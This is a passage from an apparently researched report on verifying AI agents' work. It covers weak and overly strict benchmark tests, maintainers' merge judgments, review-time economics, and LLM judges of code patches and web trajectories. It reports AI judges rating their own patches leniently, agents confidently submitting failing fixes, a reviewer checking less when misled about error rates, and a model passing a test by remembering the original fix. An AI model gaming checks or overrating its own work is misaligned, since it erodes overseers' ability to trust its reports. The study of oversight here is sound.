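1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. From these records it picks up to ten functions that tests call directly and that lead, in as few steps as possible, to code changed by either patch.
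2. For each function, it gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code. The model reasons about how the patches might behave differently and writes ten test files.
3. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
4. The tool runs each promising test 20 times under each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

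PatchDiff found a test that distinguished the patch from the developer's fix for 29.6% of the plausible patches. The researchers could also run two existing test-writing tools on 133 patches. PatchDiff distinguished 56 of these from the developer's fix, and the other tools distinguished none. Those tools write tests to exercise as much code as possible, whereas PatchDiff takes both patches as input and looks for a difference in their behavior.

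A patch that behaves differently from the developer's fix may still be correct, so Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 77 differing patches against the issue, the code and the developer's fix. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct. They could not decide on the other 51 (66%) because the issue didn't specify what the program should do in the case where the patches differed.

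One of the wrong patches was for the mathematics library SymPy. When a user turned off automatic evaluation, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false error but also let imaginary coordinates through. The developer's patch instead corrected how the check recognizes an imaginary number. The researchers had to look up how two other functions worked to see the flaw in CodeStory's patch, because comparing the two patches was not enough. PatchDiff's test made the problem obvious by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate and expecting an error.

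Half of the 22 wrong patches, like this one, solved the reported problem but broke something else. Six fixed the bug for only some inputs, three made unrelated harmful changes, and two contained plain programming errors in branches that no test reached. Of the 77 patches, 27% differed from the developer's because the agent made an extra change, and only 5% because it left one out.

One of the undecided patches was for an issue about a crash when saving a figure to a file in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent's patch saved the figure without its canvas, the object that displays it, so the figure had no canvas when loaded from the file. The developer's fix made the canvas available after loading. The issue was only about the crash, so whether the agent's patch is acceptable depends on what users want to do with a loaded figure.

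| Agent | Passes the benchmark's tests | Also passes all the project's tests | Passes the benchmark's tests, with no difference found by PatchDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too harsh because some of the differing patches are fine. Wang and colleagues extrapolated from their sample and added the patches that had failed existing tests but that PatchDiff hadn't flagged. They estimated that 11% of plausible patches are wrong and that the agents' scores are about 6.4 percentage points too high (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31% instead of 11%.

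In the terms used for the refund verifier, the 11% estimate means the tests have a precision of about 89%. If every patch that failed the tests was wrong, the tests passed roughly 97 of 720 wrong attempts, a false acceptance rate of about 13%. That is fairly good for an automatic check, but not good enough to merge code without reading it.

Yu and colleagues used a similar method. Their program uses GPT-4o to choose where in the project a new test belongs, narrowing from file to function to line, and then to write tests there. If the agent's patch and the developer's fix get different results, two people with four years of testing experience review the case. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Agents had produced 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of these (15.7%) failed the new tests. That percentage covers only tasks with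 known weak tests, so it can't be compared directly with the 11% above.

Yu and colleagues also found that the benchmark's script sometimes misread the test logs. The script extracts each test's name from the log, but when an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name. A better script changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and showed that 79 patches marked as passing had failed. The two kinds of correction together changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions. The top two agents, previously at 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

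Both studies depended on having a correct fix to compare with. A supervisor checking an agent's patch for a new bug doesn't have one, and writing one would mean doing the task again. Writing good tests may not be much easier. *UTBoost* describes generating tests and patches as "inherently similar tasks", since both require finding the relevant place in the code and writing code for it.

### Correct patches that fail

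The hidden tests also reject some correct patches. Developers wrote them to confirm one fix, usually their own, and had no reason to allow for others. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three labelling each task. In 61.1% of the tasks, at least one of the three thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and in 38.3%, at least one thought the issue was too vague.

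In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out and agreed on the wording of a warning while discussing the pull request. The hidden test checks for that exact wording, but the agent can't see that discussion. An agent would fail if it made the setting work, or if it phased the setting out with a differently worded warning.

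OpenAI removed every task in which any of the three developers saw a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. This filter was deliberately cautious, but many faulty tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

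In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a specific implementation. For example, one task, based on an issue for the code checker Pylint, was to make diagrams show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch without a function of that name fails before any test of the diagrams can run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three problems, but the task description included only one of them. Agents that correctly fixed that problem failed the tests for the other two.

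The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. This would be a modest problem for an agent that solves a third of the tasks, as one running on GPT-4o did when the benchmark came out in August 2024. By early 2026 the highest score was 80.9%, and the faulty tasks could account for most of the tasks that the top agent failed.

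Some models still solved tasks whose tests should have been nearly impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from Django's release notes. When tests require a name that the issue doesn't make clear, a correct patch can fail, and an agent that has seen the original fix has an advantage unrelated to its skill at repairing bugs.

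OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public set as 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents that could run the code then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

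The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, because people can look into why a good attempt failed but rarely investigate a pass.

Other audits of SWE-bench Pro also found serious problems, but they differ on how many. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a full audit posted on LessWrong, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact class names that the maintainers had used. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve checked 30 randomly chosen tasks using attempts from ten model configurations. The hidden tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve sells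 a competing benchmark, and it used a language model to decide which patches were correct, so these rates include that model's mistakes. Still, the audits together suggest that the tests reject good work at least as often as they accept bad work.

### What maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch even if it works. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches as they would any other contribution. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

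The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the main analysis, METR sent them only patches that had passed the hidden tests and counted the rest as rejected. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and could either accept it or request changes. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them to overlook patches that didn't add tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

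Among the AI patches, METR included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the AI acceptance rates by it. If a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge them on 25%, the normalized merge rate is 25/68, or about 37%. This narrows the gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate from 35 percentage points to 23.

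The gap averaged 34.9 points across the five models before normalization and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it. METR concludes that about half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem in the issue, and some mainly because they broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. Claude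 Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

Only some of these rejected patches should have failed the tests. A clumsy patch that makes the program behave as the issue asks is correct in that sense, so it should pass. "Correct" can also mean that the project can use the patch as it is, which the tests don't measure. The difference matters for delegation, because somebody still has to tidy up a clumsy patch or send it back.

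To check whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR also asked them how far each patch had progressed towards something they would merge, and counted anything over 80% as a pass. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The share of AI patches that met it was still about half the share that passed the tests, so minor details can't explain most of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments.

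METR also expressed the gap as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can handle bugs that take a person about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes if it means satisfying the maintainers. METR is confident that the first figure is much higher than the second but not about the exact numbers, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the method has to extrapolate. The evidence on trends is even weaker. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference largely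 disappears if the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial because the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't use their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and agents have improved considerably since, but the finding that test scores and merge rates measure different things will probably still hold.

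### Experts who reject merged code

The 68% figure depends as much on the maintainers as on the agents. All 47 patches had already passed review in the same projects, yet experts rejected nearly a third of them. Standards may have changed since the original merge, and maintainers of the same project may differ in taste. Either way, a single expert's decision is a noisy measure of whether a patch is good enough.

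Dividing by 68% corrects for only part of this noise. Let p be the share of reviewed patches that are really good enough to merge, r the maintainers' false rejection rate and a their false acceptance rate. The share they accept is

A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If maintainers never accept a bad patch, then a = 0 and p = A/(1 − r). With r = 32%, this is METR's calculation. If maintainers sometimes do accept bad patches, this calculation overstates the agents' performance. Suppose they accept 40% of the agents' patches. METR's method gives p = 59%, but if maintainers accept one bad patch in ten, the true figure is 52%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%.

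Experts in other fields disagree about as often. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, OpenAI had experts compare pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that two experts agreed 71% of the time. With this much disagreement, a supervisor who wants a reliable verdict may have to pay for several reviews.

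### How long review takes compared with doing the work

METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the fix themselves, but its write-up reports neither. GDPval compares the two times for professional work in general. The experts who wrote its 220 public tasks said that one took 404 minutes on average to complete. Patwardhan and colleagues used monitoring software to measure how long an expert needed to assess the results, and the average was 109 minutes, about 27% as long as the work itself.

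That is a real saving, but a much smaller one than in sudoku, where checking takes almost no time compared with solving. The ratio is also rough, because people can overestimate or underestimate their own working time. The reviewers were ranking at least two pieces of work, which takes longer than reading one, but they did not have to find every mistake or take responsibility for the result.

Whether a review saves time overall depends on how often the work passes. Let H be the time an expert needs to do the task, R the time to review it, M the time the model takes, and w the chance that its work is good enough. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task when the result falls short, the expected time is

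M + R + (1 − w)H.

This is less than H only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, so the break-even point is 113.5/404, or 28%. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human version 39% of the time. If w is 39%, the expected time is 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time, so trying that model first would slow the expert down.

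The calculation underestimates how useful the models are, because an expert can often repair a poor draft without starting over. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore also calculates the speed-up for the opposite extreme, in which every draft is acceptable. The expert still has to review each draft, so the speed-up can't exceed 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times. This limit holds however good the model becomes, unless review gets faster or experts review only some of the drafts.

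For software, the measurements are less direct. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an earlier METR trial in which developers worked on their own projects with and without AI. In screen recordings of 44 issues where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also did much of the work themselves and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so the 9% doesn't show how long review takes compared with coding. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code. Overall, the developers took 19% longer with AI than without, although METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models now speed developers up.

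Agents that write whole patches leave more for the reviewer to work out. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what software practitioners write about reviewing, quotes one as saying that reviewing AI code means "reconstructing intent". A human colleague can explain why they made a change. Without that explanation, the reviewer must infer what the patch was for before judging whether it succeeds, which brings the work of checking closer to that of fixing the bug.

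Review time is also partly a choice. Lijo models a reviewer who looks for a single mistake and, if there is one, needs κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

so each extra minute helps less than the one before. Let q be the share of drafts with a mistake, F the minutes needed to fix a mistake that the reviewer finds, and c the minutes that a missed mistake costs later. A reviewer who wants to minimize the total time should check for

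V = κ ln(q/q₀) minutes, where q₀ = κ/(c − F),

and should not check at all if q is below q₀. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find a mistake and 10 to fix it, while a missed one costs 600. Then q₀ is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and if 1% do, less than one minute.

In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with a mistake. A better agent lets the reviewer work faster, but that percentage doesn't fall until the agent is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Confirming that an agent has reached that point takes about 350 thorough checks in a row without finding a mistake. The exact results depend on the formula assumed for finding mistakes, but under any such formula, a reviewer who overestimates the agent will check too little.

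Lijo tested that last prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Three in ten briefs contained a planted error. When the instructions gave this rate, the reviewer caught every error. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that revealed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line.

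## Judging a bug fix without the hidden tests

Hidden tests come from a developer's finished fix, so a new bug has none. Even finished fixes often come without tests. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected small, self-contained pull requests from popular Python projects for *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* and found that only 28% included changes to tests.

A judge can still read a patch and reason about what the code will do. This avoids setting up a running copy of the project, but *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that it can be less reliable than running tests, and that surface features such as coding style sometimes influence the verdict. The difference in reliability depends largely on what else the judge can see.

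### With the developer's fix in view

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave judges a lot of information and asked them to predict whether a patch would get the same test results as the developer's fix, without running any of the project's code. They used 200 patches that an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified. Half of the patches passed the hidden tests.

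In the simplest version, the model saw the issue, the patch and the developer's fix, and judged the patch in a single call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. Adding the full text of the modified files raised these figures to 82% and 87.5%. A program that only measures how similar the patch's text is to the developer's fix got 73%, using the cutoff that worked best on these patches.

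In the fuller version, the model was an *interacting judge*, which can open files or run commands before it decides. It could search the whole repository and read the code of the hidden tests. This access alone made little difference, with Sonnet at 84.5% and Opus at 87%. A template that made the judge go through the tests one at a time helped more, raising Sonnet to 91.5% and Opus to 93%. For each test, the judge had to trace the code path under both patches, state whether each patch would pass, and compare the results.

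One pair of patches for Django shows why tracing helps. Both were meant to print years before 1000 with two digits, so that 476 becomes "76". One patch called `format`, which in that file is a function that expects a date and stops with an error when it gets a number. Without the template, the judge assumed that the patch used Python's built-in `format`, which would have given the right result, and called the patches equivalent. When the judge used the template, it looked up the definition and found the problem.

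The 93% is weak evidence of how well a judge would check a fix for a new bug, because the developer's fix and the tests give the judge most of what a solver lacks. A solver starts from a description of a symptom and has to find the faulty code, work out what the maintainers want and write a change. The developer's fix shows where the fault is and what behavior the maintainers chose, and the tests show which cases matter. The judge only has to decide whether the proposed fix behaves like the developer's in those cases, which still took Opus 38 steps on average.

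The remaining errors are also mostly the more dangerous kind, in which the judge calls two patches equivalent when they behave differently. Ugare and Chandra built a harder set of 170 pairs, in many of which the patches looked alike but got different test results. The template raised Opus's accuracy on these from 78% to 89%. The share of equivalent pairs that it called different fell from 22% to 7%, but the share of different pairs that it called equivalent fell only from 21% to 17%. When the judge missed a difference, it had usually failed to follow some path through the code or overlooked something that a test checked.

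*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took away the hidden tests but kept the developer's fix. It measured judges by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct patch above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. Half the patches were correct, so for a judge that answers only yes or no, AUC equals accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 75.9% on patches for SWE-bench Verified and 59.5% on patches for a benchmark in several programming languages. Opus 4.5 had the same information when it reached 86% in a single call, so such results depend heavily on the model and on which patches it judges.

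Zeng and colleagues also trained a small judge with 9 billion parameters. It writes a few questions about the bug, sends helper agents to search the repository for answers, and then gives its verdict. It scored 81.0% and 72.1% on the two sets. On the first set it scored 78.3% without any questions, so the searching added less than three points. The judge took about 3 minutes to check a patch that took the agent 38 minutes to write. But this time saving also depends on somebody having already fixed the bug.

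### With only the issue and the patches

Xu and colleagues trained a judge, R4P, that predicts which of four candidate patches are correct. Its input is the issue and the patches, without the developer's fix, the tests or the repository. They tested it on 1,340 patches by four agents, about half of which were correct. R4P classified 72.2% of the patches correctly, compared with 76.2% for GPT-5.

A stricter measure counts a group of four patches as correct only if the judge gets all four right. R4P did this for 41.8% of groups and GPT-5 for 41.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly as accurate as R4P on single patches, did it for only 30.4%. A coin toss would get half of the patches right but only one group in 16. If R4P's errors were independent, it would have got about 27% of groups right, so its errors must cluster in certain issues. The verdicts alone don't show a supervisor which issues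 those are.

Some errors in judging patches are surprisingly basic. In one Django issue, Django skipped an optional component but still passed on the handler it had converted for that component. The two correct patches kept the converted handler in a temporary variable until it was certain that the component was in use. Another patch created the component before converting the handler, so the component received the wrong kind of handler. R4P accepted this patch on the grounds that the conversion came first, although the code had the opposite order.

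R4P could at least compare each patch with others. Xu and colleagues found that models accepted many more wrong patches when they judged each one alone. Before any extra training, the model they used to build R4P was right 55.9% of the time on single patches and 61.9% on groups. A judge can learn which details matter by comparing competing patches, but a person who asks one agent for one fix has only one patch. The judge could instead search the repository for the missing context, but Xu and colleagues concluded that finding all the relevant code usually takes as much work as writing the patch, and is still inaccurate.

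### Putting judging and solving on one scale

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 as solving 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The model judged patches for the same benchmark with 93% accuracy. The gap between these percentages doesn't show how much easier judging is, because guessing scores 50% at judging when half the patches are correct, but almost nothing at solving.

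One way to compare them is to imagine a checker who ignores the patch at first, fixes the bug independently, and then passes the patch only if it behaves like their own fix. Suppose the checker's fix is right with probability s, the comparison is perfect, and the checker never makes the same mistake as the agent. The checker then passes a correct patch with probability s and always rejects a wrong one. If half the patches are correct, the checker's accuracy is

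A = (1 + s) / 2, so s = 2A − 1.

A judge with accuracy A is therefore about as useful as a checker who can fix a share 2A − 1 of the bugs. Tossing a coin is equivalent to being able to fix none. GPT-5's accuracy of 76.2% is equivalent to fixing 52% of the bugs, and Opus 4.5's 93% to fixing 86%. That 86% is still higher than the 76.8% Opus 4.5 solves, but as a judge it had the developer's fix and the tests.

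A fairer comparison would use one model on one set of issues, with no answer supplied. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each model wrote a patch for each task. A new agent using the same model then read the patch, explored the patched repository without running anything, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The last column of the table uses the formula above, which also gives the imaginary checker's AUC.

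| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success | AUC, ordinary review | AUC, told to look for bugs | AUC from redoing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% | 64% |

The ordinary reviews were barely better than guessing, and worse than the imaginary checker for all three models. Reading the patch did not seem to help. When the models estimated their chances from the issue and the repository, before any patch existed, their AUCs were 62%, 53% and 64%. In one task, for the web browser qutebrowser, the early estimate was 45% because a solution would need the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

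These figures are rough because they come from only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex's ordinary review runs from 46% to 70%, which includes the imaginary checker's score. The tests are also a poor standard because many SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. When the tests reject a correct patch, a judge that accepts it is marked wrong. The judges are probably somewhat better than the table suggests, but the table gives no evidence that a model can judge hard bug fixes more accurately than it can produce them.

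Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it less confident in the patches. Across the three models, the share of failed patches that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell about equally for good and bad patches, so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, it fell more for bad patches, but with so few tasks this could be chance.

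When a search for bugs succeeds, its result is at least easy to check. One patch for the book catalogue Open Library added an identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because a later function would drop the identifier from the output. A person can confirm that by reading one function, which is the kind of check Christiano had in mind.

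### When the judge misreads the issue too

Reading the code more carefully does not help if the judge has misunderstood what the code is for. In the earlier example of group refunds, the issue asked the function to skip missing fares. An agent might take this to mean skipping any group with a missing fare, and write the patch that returns 0 for the whole group. Its own tests would then expect 0. A judge that misread the issue the same way would conclude that the patch is correct.

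This is most likely when the judge and the agent are the same model. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that confidently submit failing patches and make the same wrong fix when they repeat the task. Agreement between two runs is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Models can also be lenient towards work that appears to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The AUC was 99% when a model rated its patch in a new conversation, but fell to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, mainly because wrong patches got higher ratings. The 99% is so far above the other results that the wrong patches must have been unusually easy to spot, but the drop is still a good reason to review patches in a new conversation, which removes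 the leniency but not the misreading.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, try to deal with the misreading directly. Their method, RETRACE, hides the issue from the model for part of the review:

1. From the issue and the agent's trajectory, but not the patch, the model reconstructs the agent's reasoning and the repair it intended.
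2. From the patch and a version of the trajectory with the issue removed, the model works out what problem the patch appears to solve.
3. The model compares this problem with the real issue and decides whether they are the same, partly the same or different.
4. It also checks the patch against the intended repair. If something doesn't match, the agent gets a plan for revising the patch, and the review starts again from step 2 or, if the reasoning was at fault, from step 1.

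For the refund patch, step 2 might produce "a group with any missing fare should get no refund". According to the issue, the function should skip missing fares. The mistake is much easier to see by comparing that sentence with the issue than by reading the code.

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini solved 56.2% of the issues on its own and 63.2% with RETRACE. MiniMax M2.5 improved less, from 75.8% to 79.4%. Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its patch against the issue and revises it up to three times. Self-Refine slightly lowered both models' scores, to 54.8% and 74.0%. This suggests that hiding the issue, or at least the more structured review, matters more than extra effort. The evidence is weaker for OpenHands, another agent program, where Self-Refine alone raised GPT-5 mini's score on 120 issues from 37.5% to 53.3%, and RETRACE raised it to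 56.7%.

These scores depend on both the quality of the verdicts and the agent's skill at revising. Li and colleagues don't report how often RETRACE passes wrong patches or rejects correct ones, so its value as a verifier on its own is unknown. The review's independence is also limited, because the same model writes the patch and carries out every step, and the trajectory in step 2 still reflects what the agent chose to look at. If the issue is vague, there is little to compare the reconstructed problem with.

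RETRACE comes fairly close to solving the task again. To work out what a patch is for, the model must understand how the surrounding code behaves before and after the change, which is much of the work of fixing a bug. The model can skip the search for the faulty code, because the patch and trajectory point to a place, and it has to write a fix only if it finds a mismatch. But if the agent changed the wrong place, the model must find the right one itself.

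### Choosing among several patches

Choosing the best of several patches is easier than deciding whether one is correct, because the judge only has to rank them. Researchers compare the success rate of the chosen patches with the average for a single attempt and with the rate a perfect judge would achieve, which is the share of issues for which at least one attempt is correct.

For every issue in SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and had an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose among the three. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, ran one model eight times on each issue and compared several ways of choosing. The table shows the best method that used finished attempts, in which a model looks at all the attempts, writes criteria for the issue and scores each attempt against them.

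| Attempts | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | At least one right | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each from three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Eight from Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% | 27% |
| Eight from Qwen 3.6 27B | 64.5% | 69.4% | 78.6% | 35% |

The judges achieved between a quarter and about a third of the gain that a perfect judge would have achieved. In the first row, even that fraction overstates how much the judge helped, because always choosing Opus 4.5's patch would have solved 76.8% of the issues. The judge added only 1.4 points to that, or seven issues out of 500.

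Yao and colleagues did better with a method that scores unfinished attempts, drops the weak ones and continues the promising ones. It reached 67.6% with Nemotron and 71.4% with Qwen, or about half of the possible gain. The judge influences which patches the agent goes on to write, so the result no longer measures checking alone. The judge also had notes on past judging mistakes, which a stronger model had drawn from other issues whose test results were known.

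The "at least one right" column makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are. It counts any patch that passes the hidden tests, and eight attempts give a wrong patch more chances to pass them. A judge that correctly rejected such a patch would lose a point.

Ranking also doesn't settle whether a user with a new bug should accept the top-ranked patch. All eight of Nemotron's attempts were wrong for 24% of the issues, so a judge that always picks a winner would have returned a wrong patch for each of them. To withhold such a patch, the judge must detect that even the best one is wrong, and the reviews on SWE-bench Pro were poor at that.

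## Web tasks judged from the recorded trajectory

Evaluators of web agents often judge only the recorded trajectory, because a purchase or booking on a live website happens once and the page may look different an hour later. Evaluators of code can instead apply a patch to a fresh copy of a project and run it as often as necessary. Judging the trajectory requires no access to the website's database and no test written for the task, but the judge has to work out from the record whether the user got what they asked for.

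### What the judge receives

If the agent handled the airline refund through a website, the trajectory might contain 30 screenshots, 30 clicks or other actions with a sentence or two of reasoning for each, and a final message saying that the refund is on its way. It may also contain each page's *accessibility tree*, a text outline of headings, links, buttons and fields that browsers produce for screen readers.

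A judge can't trust every part of the trajectory equally. A screenshot taken after the agent pressed the refund button comes from the airline's website. The agent writes the reasoning and the closing message, and if it misread a page, it will report what it thought happened. The list of actions shows that the agent pressed the button, but not that this had any effect. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a judge. The judge can use an agent's claim, or a screenshot from before the action, to decide where to look, but neither is enough to show that the agent met a requirement.

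### What judges could do in 2025

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested many such judges against expert labels. Agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks ranged from shopping and posting on forums to updating schedules on ServiceNow, a platform for company IT departments. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the resulting 1,302 trajectories. They could open the website when the screenshots were not enough, so they sometimes had information the judges lacked. A second person also labelled GPT-4o's trajectories on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and the two labels for success matched 89.3% of the time.

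None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. GPT-4o came closest, at 69.8%, when it read the agent's actions and reasoning, along with the accessibility tree of the final page. It passed 83.1% of the successful attempts.

The precision is low partly because only about 27% of the 1,302 attempts succeeded. If that share also holds for the attempts used in the test, GPT-4o marked about 14% of the failed attempts as successful. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the same error rates would give a precision of about 86%.

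To compare judging with doing, we can subtract a judge's pass rate on wrong attempts from its pass rate on correct ones. The judge is about as useful as the imaginary checker from the bug-fix comparison would be if that checker could do this share of the tasks. For GPT-4o, the share is 83% − 14%, or about 69%. As an agent, GPT-4o completed 42% of the tasks in WebArena, 36% of those in VisualWebArena, which require understanding images, and 18% of those in WorkArena++, which require many steps in ServiceNow. Judging web tasks therefore seems to have been easier for GPT-4o than doing them, which was not the case for the hard bug fixes in SWE-bench Pro.

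Many of the failures were easy to spot, however. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that the agent ran out of steps in 707 of the 1,302 trajectories, and that 94% of these were failures. A supervisor would need help with the trajectories that the agent ended itself, about half of which were successful.

Each of the five benchmarks also has hand-written rules for judging attempts. These had a precision of 83.8%, better than any of the 12 judges, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful attempts. One task was to find the national park closest to Maine's largest city. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park but failed because it answered in a full sentence and the rule accepted only the park's name. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under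 the rules (29.5% to 25.6%) but a lower one when experts judged the attempts (33.3% to 42.3%).

### What screenshots and page structure add

Screenshots show layout, pictures and error messages as a person would see them. An accessibility tree gives the exact text and includes attributes invisible in a screenshot, but it can't show, for example, which cereal box has a cartoon on it. Lù and colleagues measured what each contributes by varying the input to a judge based on GPT-4o mini.

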